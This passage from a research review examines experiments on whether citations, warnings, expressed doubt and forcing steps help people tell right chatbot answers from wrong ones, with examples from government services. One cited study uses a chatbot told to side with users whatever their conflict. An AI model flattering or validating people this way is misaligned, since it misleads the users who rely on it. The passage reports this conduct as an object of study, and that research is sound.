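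A chatbot's errors are also hard to notice from the text alone. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about mathematics, gardening and medicine before learning which were correct. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a statistically reliable but tiny difference. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55% of the time. People who check only the answers that look suspicious will therefore miss most errors.

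The objection holds for questions where little is at stake, and the formula gives the same result there. It is also right that users have good reason to expect a government's chatbot to be as dependable as its leaflets. But users can still lose money by not checking. If one answer in ten is wrong, checking the answer to a £500 question saves £40 on average, even for a person who reasonably believes the check is unnecessary.

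### Checking as a routine

Each account so far has implied that people who trust a chatbot more will check it less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that frequent users may check routinely, much as a writer proofreads a page without suspecting a particular mistake. In older research on reliance, people often had to accept or reject a single recommendation with no practical way to check it first. Chatbot users can look something up in another window, so they can check an answer even when they have no special reason to doubt it.

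In an online survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and 36.6% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers. The correlation between the two responses was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so in this sample more trusting people were not noticeably less likely to say they check. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.15 to 0.17, excludes a moderate or strong negative link but not a weak one.

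Some of the written comments fit the idea that people check answers out of routine. One person wrote that they usually trust the response when they have supplied all the necessary data, but "always check" it. When asked which outputs they always verify, 68% of respondents chose facts, 52% chose numbers and 37% chose creative ideas. People seem to use the type of content as a rule of thumb for what to check, which would spare them from judging how likely each answer is to be wrong. Such a rule could catch errors in fluent answers that arouse no suspicion.

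The correlation between trust and checking depends partly on five people who gave the same response to all ten scaled questions, perhaps without reading them. Someone who ticks "agree" throughout will look both trusting and careful, which pushes the correlation upwards. When Pyae removed these five, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae treats this as the same result, but it is compatible with either no link or a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. Measuring each attitude with a single question would make such a tendency look weaker than it is.

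Pyae's sample also differs sharply from the people who depend most on public information. Over half were aged 18 to 24, 70% were students, and about three quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering. Pyae recruited them from technology-oriented online communities and acknowledges that the result needs testing among older and less technical people. A pensioner with a question about Pension Credit may have no quick way to confirm the answer, unlike a student who can often check a calculus answer in a minute by working it through.

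The survey's main limitation is that it records what people say they do, which they may exaggerate. Some exaggeration would not by itself create a zero correlation, but if nearly everyone claims to check because it is the respectable answer, the survey can't distinguish people who check from those who don't. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, high-trust users who saw Google's summaries clicked less.

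Older evidence gives some support to the idea that trusting people can also be vigilant. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people with more complacent attitudes towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for less complacent people. This may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what a system can do. It is easier to test whether checking is a stable personal habit by watching people than by asking them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some highly trusting participants accepted a chatbot's answers unchecked even though they had fact-checking tools available.

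## Experiments on showing citations

Most people who see a link never open it, so its main effect may be on how they judge the answer. Experiments can measure this effect, which click records can't, by showing some people an answer with links and others the same answer without them. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments, links raised people's trust even when the links were useless. In another, links made people less likely to accept wrong answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots in real conversations, cites evidence for both effects.

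### Links and trust

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people from the recruitment site Prolific each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice, as reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). The researchers cut each reply to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got relevant links. The researchers found these by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used those pages to write it. The other 87 people got random links, which came from earlier participants' questions.

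Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar traits, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The increase was 0.27 points smaller with random citations, or about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. They report no test comparing all the answers with random citations to those with none, and chance could explain a difference of 0.13. The unadjusted averages imply a rise closer to 0.25 points. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

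The experiment's design is a better reason to believe the conclusion. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and the web address showed only when someone moved the mouse over it. Anyone who didn't do this saw the same screen whether the link was relevant or random, so a random citation must have reassured them as much as a relevant one.

People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Of the 197 people, 83 checked at least one answer. That included 59 of the 101 who saw five citations but only 24 of the 96 who saw one, perhaps partly because a mouse is more likely to cross one of five citation numbers by accident than a single one.

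The 0.27-point drop in trust with random links is surprisingly large given how rarely people checked them. The answers with random links that people checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. If people checked one answer in ten, this difference would lower the overall average by only about 0.06. Much of the gap between relevant and random links probably reflects chance differences between the 110 people in one group and the 87 in the other.

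People who checked an answer also tended to trust it less. Ding and colleagues did not randomise checking, so people may have checked the answers they already doubted, or seeing the link's address may have lowered their trust. The researchers favour the first explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to make a random half of the participants open the links.

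*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found a much smaller effect in a sample 16 times as large. The researchers showed 4,927 Americans nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. A random group of 785 saw the answers with reference links, and 814 saw the same text without links.

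The links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12 on a 7-point scale. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group labels 500 times, chance alone produced differences that large about 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing, so the effects are probably real, but tiny. They were larger for people without a college degree and for people who had never worked in the technology industry.

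Li and Aral also tested the effect of faulty links by making a second version of seven of the nine answers, each with one faulty link. The link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person saw the faulty version of three answers. The faulty links lowered trust by 0.02 points and willingness to share by 0.01, both well within what chance could produce. Participants spent the most time on the first answer, but even those who saw a faulty link there did not trust that answer noticeably less.

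Li and Aral summarise this as people trusting references even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". However, they changed only one link and left the text of the answer alone, so their experiment shows that people overlook a bad link, but not that a link makes people believe a false statement. They also counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating questions, so it is unclear how many people opened the links. People who had links made about a third of a click more per page than people who didn't, so they probably opened links infrequently.

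Strong prior beliefs may weaken the effect of citations. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), an experiment published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 66 liberals and conservatives rated screenshots of chatbot replies on six divisive topics. The researchers had told ChatGPT to reply as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, with three citations or none. On a 7-point scale, participants rated replies that confirmed their presumed beliefs 0.55 points higher for competence and 0.97 points higher for morality than replies that challenged them. Citations made no significant difference to either score, whichever side the reply took.

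A study of 66 people could easily miss an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. Still, the two studies agree on particular topics. In the larger one, links clearly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not about gun control, immigration or health care. The last three were also among the six divisive topics. Few people have a political view on when a tax return is due, so these results provide little evidence about most official information. They might apply to someone already convinced that they qualify for a benefit.

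### Links and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured over-reliance by comparing how often people accepted right and wrong answers, which none of the experiments above did. In its first study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and in 9 of those the person submitted the same wrong answer.

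The participants then repeated the questions with suggested prompts, such as a request for sources. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. For example, one person asked how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the person believed its answer until they looked at the sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

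Sixteen people on video calls are too few to measure an effect, so Kim and colleagues used what they had seen to design an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person used a fictional chatbot called Theta to help answer eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it gave an explanation and whether it listed three clickable sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once.

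Theta was therefore wrong half the time, but participants did not know that. They could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened them had a good chance of finding evidence against a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of participants whose final answer matched Theta's.

| Theta's answer | No sources | Sources |
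|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6. The rise alone could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why sources had opposite effects on right and wrong answers. Sources therefore helped people rely on Theta more appropriately, whereas explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

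The bottom row is closest to ordinary use, since chatbots nearly always explain their answers. In that row, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 6 points, and more than three quarters of people still accepted them. Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

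The high rates in the table partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Some participants would have chosen the wrong answer even without a chatbot. So 68.2% is a poor estimate of over-reliance on a tax or benefits chatbot. The drop from 78.2% is more informative because both figures come from the same kinds of question.

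Sources also made people more confident in their final answers. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 if Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 if it was wrong. Two thirds of people still accepted the wrong answers, so the links probably made many of them more confident in a mistaken answer.

The time people spent suggests that some of them noticed when the sources contradicted Theta's answer. When Theta gave no explanation, showing sources added about 11 seconds if its answer was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

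People opened a source in about 26% of the tasks that offered any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no sources. Kim and colleagues did not randomise clicking, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. People who opened a source still answered wrongly nearly two thirds of the time, perhaps in some cases because they did not find the relevant sentence on a long web page.

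### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment also rated how well each response justified its answer. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised that rating from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though it also led fewer people to accept the answer. With only the ratings, Kim and colleagues would have concluded that links create unearned trust, much as Ding and colleagues did.

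People can also trust a language model less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that breaks answers about research papers into separate claims and matches each one with evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model moderately less with this display, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Trust ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether people accept an answer.

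The experiments also differed in what a link could reveal, and in how often people looked.

| Experiment | What people did | What the links could reveal | How often people looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Rated trust | A relevant or unrelated web address | 10% of answers (mouse over link) |
| Li and Aral | Rated trust and willingness to share | A broken or irrelevant page; the answer's text never changed | Not recorded separately |
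| *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* | Rated trust | Nothing, because people saw screenshots | Impossible |
| Kim and colleagues | Chose an answer | Usually, evidence against a wrong answer | 26% of tasks (opened a source) |

An unrelated or broken page can show that a citation is bad, but it gives the reader no reason to prefer a different answer. Only Kim and colleagues regularly gave people a page that could correct a mistake, so only their experiment was a fair test of whether links reduce over-reliance.

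Pay does not explain the difference. Ding and colleagues paid each participant $2, Li and Aral paid $2.40, and Kim and colleagues paid $3.75. None of them offered a bonus for correct answers, although the maze experiments described earlier found that higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance. The tasks did differ. Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to one of two answers and could be wrong, so they had more reason to check the sources than people rating their trust. A person with a real benefit claim has much more at stake than any of these participants and might check more.

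A simple formula shows how links can both help and harm. Suppose a share o of people open the links, and that seeing the page lowers their chance of accepting a wrong answer by g. Suppose also that links reassure everyone else, and raise their chance of accepting it by b. Links then reduce over-reliance when:

o × g > (1 − o) × b

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a source for 25% of the wrong answers that came with sources. When they did, they accepted 63.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 80.5% when no sources were shown. If the people who opened sources were otherwise typical, opening one lowered acceptance by 17.5 percentage points. People who left the sources closed accepted 75.8%. Chance could explain the small difference from 80.5%, and there was no sign that links made these people more accepting.

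Everyday click rates are far lower than 25%. If 2% of people opened the links, and doing so still made them 17.5 points less likely to accept a wrong answer (g), links would reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 0.35 points overall. That benefit would disappear if the links reassured the other 98% enough to make them 0.36 points more likely to accept a wrong answer. None of these experiments could detect a change that small. In ordinary use, adding links probably has little effect on over-reliance in either direction unless many more people open them.

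In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy, but people did not feel they needed to check the citations.

Expertise may not remove the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of doctors who read descriptions of skin conditions, warns that a displayed source can increase reliance whether or not it supports the advice. The study had no version without citations, so it can't isolate their effect. It proposes a test that would pair right and wrong advice with evidence that supports it, contradicts it or only covers the same topic, and include a version with no citations. If that test also recorded who looked at the evidence, it would help separate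 g from b.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

If few people open links, designers can try to make sources easier to check. A reader given only a link has to find the relevant sentence, which may be deep in a long page. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well language models support medical claims, argues for showing exact quotations from the source. Software can confirm that a quotation matches the page word for word. Judging whether the quotation fully supports the claim is harder, and for that the paper uses another language model whose judgements people have checked.

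People do read evidence when it is short and easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to judge claims with help from an AI fact-checker. For each claim, they could click to reveal two passages of evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three opened none.

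That is far more than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where most people opened no sources. Some of the difference is probably due to the task, since people expect to look for evidence when fact-checking. The passages were also easier to use than whole web pages. Participants consulted them less often when the AI explained its verdict, unless the explanation seemed weak or flawed. Kim and colleagues also found that an explanation slightly reduced clicking, though this result was less certain. Chatbots that explain every answer at length may therefore discourage people from reading the source.

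Showing people passages from a source can also save time without making their checks worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Some used the full source document, others passages that a search tool had picked out of it, and others a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People with passages did about as well as people with the full document, and worked faster. The explanations were fast too, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

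The best result for showing evidence beside the answer comes from data analysis. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a citation opened a small window with the analytical steps and results behind a claim. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation. Appropriate reliance requires both changes. When the chatbot showed its computer code instead, people were worse at marking down incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to read.

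*PaperTrail* also placed evidence beside each claim, but this did not change what people did. Participants worked under time pressure, and several made few edits to the answers, so some may have noticed problems without having time to act on them. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest change.

Where the evidence appears on the screen also matters. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write short essays on policy questions with help from a chatbot, and randomly assigned them different displays of its sources. One display showed a preview when the person moved the mouse over a citation, which made it easy to check a source without leaving the text. Another kept the sources in a sidebar, level with the sentences that cited them. When answers contained many citations, the essays of people with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking and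 for combining evidence.

These results may not apply to someone who wants a quick answer. In He and Liu's experiment, everyone had to watch a video on how to use the sources, and the software rejected essays that cited fewer than four. The experiment shows how people use sources when they have to, but it can't show which display would persuade someone with a tax question to check them.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlighting, a lighter way to direct attention, on arithmetic and reading questions. The model marked the facts in each question that its reasoning relied on. The highlights helped people check answers faster and recognise correct ones, but also made them more likely to believe wrong ones. A highlighted fact can be true even if the conclusion is false. MyCity's wrong answer about tips, for example, relied on a real reporting rule.

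Colours can instead mark where an answer is doubtful. In Li and Aral's experiment, 817 people saw statements highlighted in green if Google had found similar content elsewhere and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. The researchers added the colours by hand and used orange for claims they knew other sources disputed. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18.

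Each person saw some answers with both colours and some with orange only. The orange-only answers scored 0.34 points lower for trust and 0.49 lower for sharing than those with both colours. Li and Aral describe both versions as lowering trust. But if people saw the two versions about equally often, these figures imply that most or all of the drop came from the orange-only version, and that people trusted answers with both colours about as much as answers with no highlighting.

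Lower trust is useful only if readers doubt the statements that are false. Li and Aral asked people to rate each answer as a whole, so their results can't show whether readers doubted only the orange sentences or the entire answer. People who saw highlighting also spent about 5 seconds less on each page than people who saw plain text. The highlighted answers had no links, so readers who noticed an orange sentence had no source to open. Highlighting might work better next to a source that confirms or refutes the marked sentence, but this experiment did not test that.

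### When every link leads to an official site

The findings on broken and random links apply least to official services such as GOV.UK Chat, whose users should rarely meet a dead link or a page from an unrelated site. But an official page that does not contain the answer's claim is harder to spot than one of Ding and colleagues' random links, because the address looks right. Users who only hover over the link may feel reassured when they see a government site.

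Technion's *Who says that's true?*, which summarises a study in the journal PLOS ONE, describes people who often settled for a familiar website name instead of asking who was behind the information. This habit can be useful on the open web, where it can steer people away from obscure sites. But every answer on an official service comes with a familiar name, so the name can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

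Kim and colleagues' finding applies best to answers that misstate a rule on the linked page. Like the sources in their experiment, official pages are real, relevant and mostly accurate. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline and the linked page gives the right one, a reader who opens the page can correct the mistake, as Jake Moffatt could have done with Air Canada's page. Links may correct mistakes even better in official services than in general chatbots, since a general chatbot can cite a page that repeats its error.

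Seymour and colleagues found that when people did check Copilot's answers, they often went to the same sources it had used. On the open web, this may only repeat a mistake. Official sources also make this habit safer. For a question about British tax, GOV.UK is a sensible place to check again, provided the person searches the site for other relevant pages and doesn't just reread the cited one.

A quoted passage could help users notice a wrong answer when a link alone would not. For example, GOV.UK Chat answered "No" to a question about repaying the winter fuel payment, which was wrong for a pensioner with enough other income. If the rule about total taxable income appeared directly under the "No", a pensioner who also receives rent might notice the word "total". With only a link, they would have to suspect a problem before opening it.

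Quotations help less when an answer leaves out an exception, because the system that missed the exception also chooses the quotation. In the example of downloads sold to Italy, an official sentence about UK VAT would not reveal the Italian VAT, and might make the answer more convincing. To catch this kind of error, the service would have to retrieve and show both the rule and its exceptions.

None of these experiments used a government chatbot or a question about the participant's own entitlements, so the size of each effect on an official service is unknown. Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a degree, so a test on students or technology workers could underestimate how much an official link reassures everyone else. This is a reason to test the effects on the people who depend most on such services.

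## Experiments on warnings, expressed doubt and friendly tone

A warning reaches everyone who reads the answer, whereas source links help only people who open them. Adding a warning also costs the operator almost nothing. Its effect on over-reliance depends on whether it helps readers tell wrong answers from right ones.

### Warnings on every answer

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and shows the same warning under every answer. The warning may correct someone who thought the chatbot never made mistakes, but it doesn't help them identify which 10 answers are wrong.

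When most answers are right, users who become more cautious about every answer reject many more right answers than wrong ones. The user in the first section's table accepted 85 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If a warning made that person 10% less likely to accept each answer, they would accept 76.5 right answers and 7.2 wrong ones, losing 8.5 right answers to avoid 0.8 wrong ones.

A standing warning can do better than this only if it leads people to check the answer or read it more critically. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 Americans, who each answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, then answered again. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information", because the chatbot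 might not know the person's full situation. Another group got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

| | Plain advice | With disclaimer | Answer only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 58% |
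| Logic: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| Jars: followed helpful advice | 91% | 91% | 67% |
| Jars: followed unhelpful advice | 85% | 78% | 57% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer reduced the use of wrong advice by 12 points without reducing the use of right advice. It added little time, but people rated the advice as less helpful. On the jar questions, the disclaimer's effect could be due to chance. If following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer reduced the use of helpful advice by 6 points and of unhelpful advice by 8, which suggests that it made people more cautious about advice in general.

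The favorable result is weak evidence for disclaimers on public information. It comes from only two questions and was only just statistically significant, in a study that made many comparisons. Bo and colleagues also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder to verify could only make them reread the advice. Rereading can help people spot a bad argument in a logic puzzle, but it can't tell them whether an income limit is wrong.

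Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is slightly odd, since the disclaimer did change what people did on the logic questions. A better reason to doubt that warnings change behaviour is that the participants saw only four pieces of advice in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. Someone who sees the same line under every answer for a year has far more opportunity to learn to ignore it than these participants had.

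A larger experiment tested banners that stayed on screen throughout a conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One banner only identified the chatbot as AI and made no detectable difference. Another warned that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this could harm relationships and well-being.

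The two stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which chance could explain. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them. The results support a more modest conclusion, because the effects on trust and belief are almost the same size and only the effect on trust was statistically significant. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and their data can't exclude a reduction in belief of up to about 0.20, so the banners had a small effect at best. Since the chatbot sided with everyone, the experiment also can't show whether a warning would put people off good advice.

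In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI recalled it afterwards. Talking to the chatbot still raised their support for a policy by 13.1 points out of 100, compared with 12.6 points for people who saw no label. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its effect, perhaps because they then knew what to watch for.

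### Extra steps before accepting an answer

Designers can also make an answer harder to accept without thinking. Such measures are usually called cognitive forcing functions. They come from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a hasty decision. A chatbot service could ask people to commit to their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, or to give a reason why the chatbot's answer might be wrong.

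The extra step in Bo and colleagues' experiment was working out an answer that the advice left implicit. On the logic questions, this cut the use of wrong advice by 19 points, more than the disclaimer did. It also cut the use of right advice by 8 points, though that fall could be due to chance. On the jar estimates, it reduced the use of good and bad advice almost equally, by 24 and 28 points. People also spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice as those who got plain advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate.

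This experiment may understate the effect of extra steps, because everyone had to give their own answer before seeing any advice. That requirement is itself an extra step, so even the comparison group was probably more careful than ordinary chatbot users.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. However, people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three steps meant to make them think more carefully all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites research in which a partial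 solution from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers, but a complete solution reduced it more.

These drawbacks matter more in a public service than in a laboratory puzzle. A person who gives up on a frustrating benefits chatbot may never make the claim, and the people who give up first may be those who find forms hardest. A step that collects a missing fact would be easier to justify than one that only slows people down. For example, when the pensioner asked about repaying the winter fuel payment, GOV.UK Chat could have asked whether their total taxable income was over £35,000 before it answered. The question would take a few seconds, and the correct answer depends on the reply.

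### Answers that express doubt

A chatbot can also express doubt about some answers and not others. Kim, Liao and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in September 2023 and reported it in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were right.

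One group saw only confident answers. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the doubtful phrases at random, so an answer that expressed doubt was no more likely to be wrong than one that didn't.

| | Confident AI | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
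|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 52% | 60% | 35% |
| Right final answer when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Right final answers overall | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

When the AI's answers included "I'm not sure", people gave 15 points fewer wrong answers in cases where the AI was wrong, and did no worse where it was right. The impersonal wording had a smaller effect, and its overall gain in accuracy could be due to chance. People who saw the confident version were less accurate than those with no AI, and people who saw "I'm not sure" were only about as accurate as those with no AI. The AI was wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions, so its answers could not be expected to improve accuracy beyond that.

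Although the expressions of doubt were placed at random, they probably helped people reject wrong answers in particular by prompting them to check elsewhere. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Someone who searches will usually confirm a right answer and has a chance of correcting a wrong one, so the benefit depended on a working search engine. People with no AI searched the internet for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group given confident AI answers.

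People may also treat an answer without a warning as approved, and so be less careful with it. *I'm Not Sure, But…* gives some evidence against this. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the "It's not clear" group gave the wrong answer 67% of the time, the same as people who never saw any doubt. People in the "I'm not sure" group gave the wrong answer 56% of the time, so some caution seems to have carried over to the confident answers.

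Expressing doubt also had drawbacks. In the "It's not clear" group, people answered 95% of questions correctly when the AI was right and sounded confident, but 83% when it was right and expressed doubt. People in the "I'm not sure" group were less willing to use the system, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the confident version. They spent no more time overall, about two minutes a question. Microsoft, which employed most of the researchers, now includes such phrases in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire.

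Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm quite sure it's". These rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact figures are rough. Even so, a designer who replaces "pretty" with "quite" may change the message far more than they intended.

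A follow-up study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), was less encouraging. The researchers gave 192 people with degrees eight medical questions from the same dataset as the 2024 questions, and half the AI's answers were again wrong. They replaced the random phrases with a model's own estimates of its uncertainty. One group saw a bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram that rated each step in the reasoning, and a third saw the less certain words shaded red. The researchers recorded people's clicks and searches to see whether they checked the answers.

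None of the displays made people more accurate. People who saw no estimates accepted 52% of wrong answers and 83% of right ones. With the bar, they accepted 55% and 77%. Both results were worse, though chance could explain the difference. Shaded words raised acceptance of wrong answers to 57% and of right ones to 89%, so they increased agreement without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps an answer with only a few red words looked as if someone had already checked the rest.

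The diagram left acceptance almost unchanged, but people who saw it checked answers less often. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no estimates, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. In 2024, expressions of doubt had led people to check other sources, whereas the diagram seems to have given them enough to look at that they didn't look elsewhere. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability for themselves, but there is no sign in the participants' accuracy that they judged it well.

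Labels can also make answers seem better without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, people rated answers with confidence labels or source labels highest for accuracy and trust, by small margins. The differences largely disappeared once people learned which answers were right.

### What a selective warning would need

A warning that appears on only some answers helps if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose the chatbot puts a warning on 20 answers in 100. As in the earlier examples, 10 of the 100 are wrong, and a check costs £2 of someone's time and catches four errors in five.

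| | Wrong answers among the 20 with a warning | Wrong answers among the 80 without | A check pays if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings follow the errors | 8 (40%) | 2 (2.5%) | £6.25 with a warning, £100 without |
| Warnings fall at random | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) | £25 either way |

People can use the warnings in the top row to focus on the answers that need checking. The warnings in the bottom row look just as selective, but users who follow them will miss eight of the ten errors.

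The chatbot can produce the top row only if its confidence estimates are lower when it is wrong. As with a user's confidence, good calibration isn't enough. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence estimates don't help identify the wrong answers.

Researchers get these estimates in three main ways. They can use the probability that the model assigned to each word it wrote, ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Word probabilities are easy to obtain, but they partly measure uncertainty about wording. A model may give "limit" and "threshold" similar probabilities, then give a high probability to the figure that follows, even if the figure is wrong.

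The evidence so far is that models are overconfident. Villavicencio and colleagues report that current methods often still give high confidence to wrong answers. They deliberately kept such cases in their experiment, which may be one reason their displays failed. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so newer ones may do better. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines whether a model's hedging words match its internal confidence. A chatbot could estimate its confidence poorly, or estimate it well but express it in the wrong words.

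Better estimates of accuracy seem to help when they reach the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people usually overestimate how accurate a model's answers are, especially when the explanations are long. When the researchers matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging how accurate the answers were and at telling right ones from wrong ones. Selective warnings may therefore still work despite the failures above, but they depend on the quality of the estimate behind them.

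In public information services, an answer can also mislead when the model's high confidence is justified. A chatbot can have well-founded confidence in a VAT rule even though the question doesn't say what kind of customers the firm has. It can also have high confidence in an income limit that changed last week. An estimate of confidence in the text would miss both problems. A warning for the first would have to depend on whether the question includes the facts needed to apply the rule, and a warning for the second on the date of the source.

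### A friendly tone, and who checks

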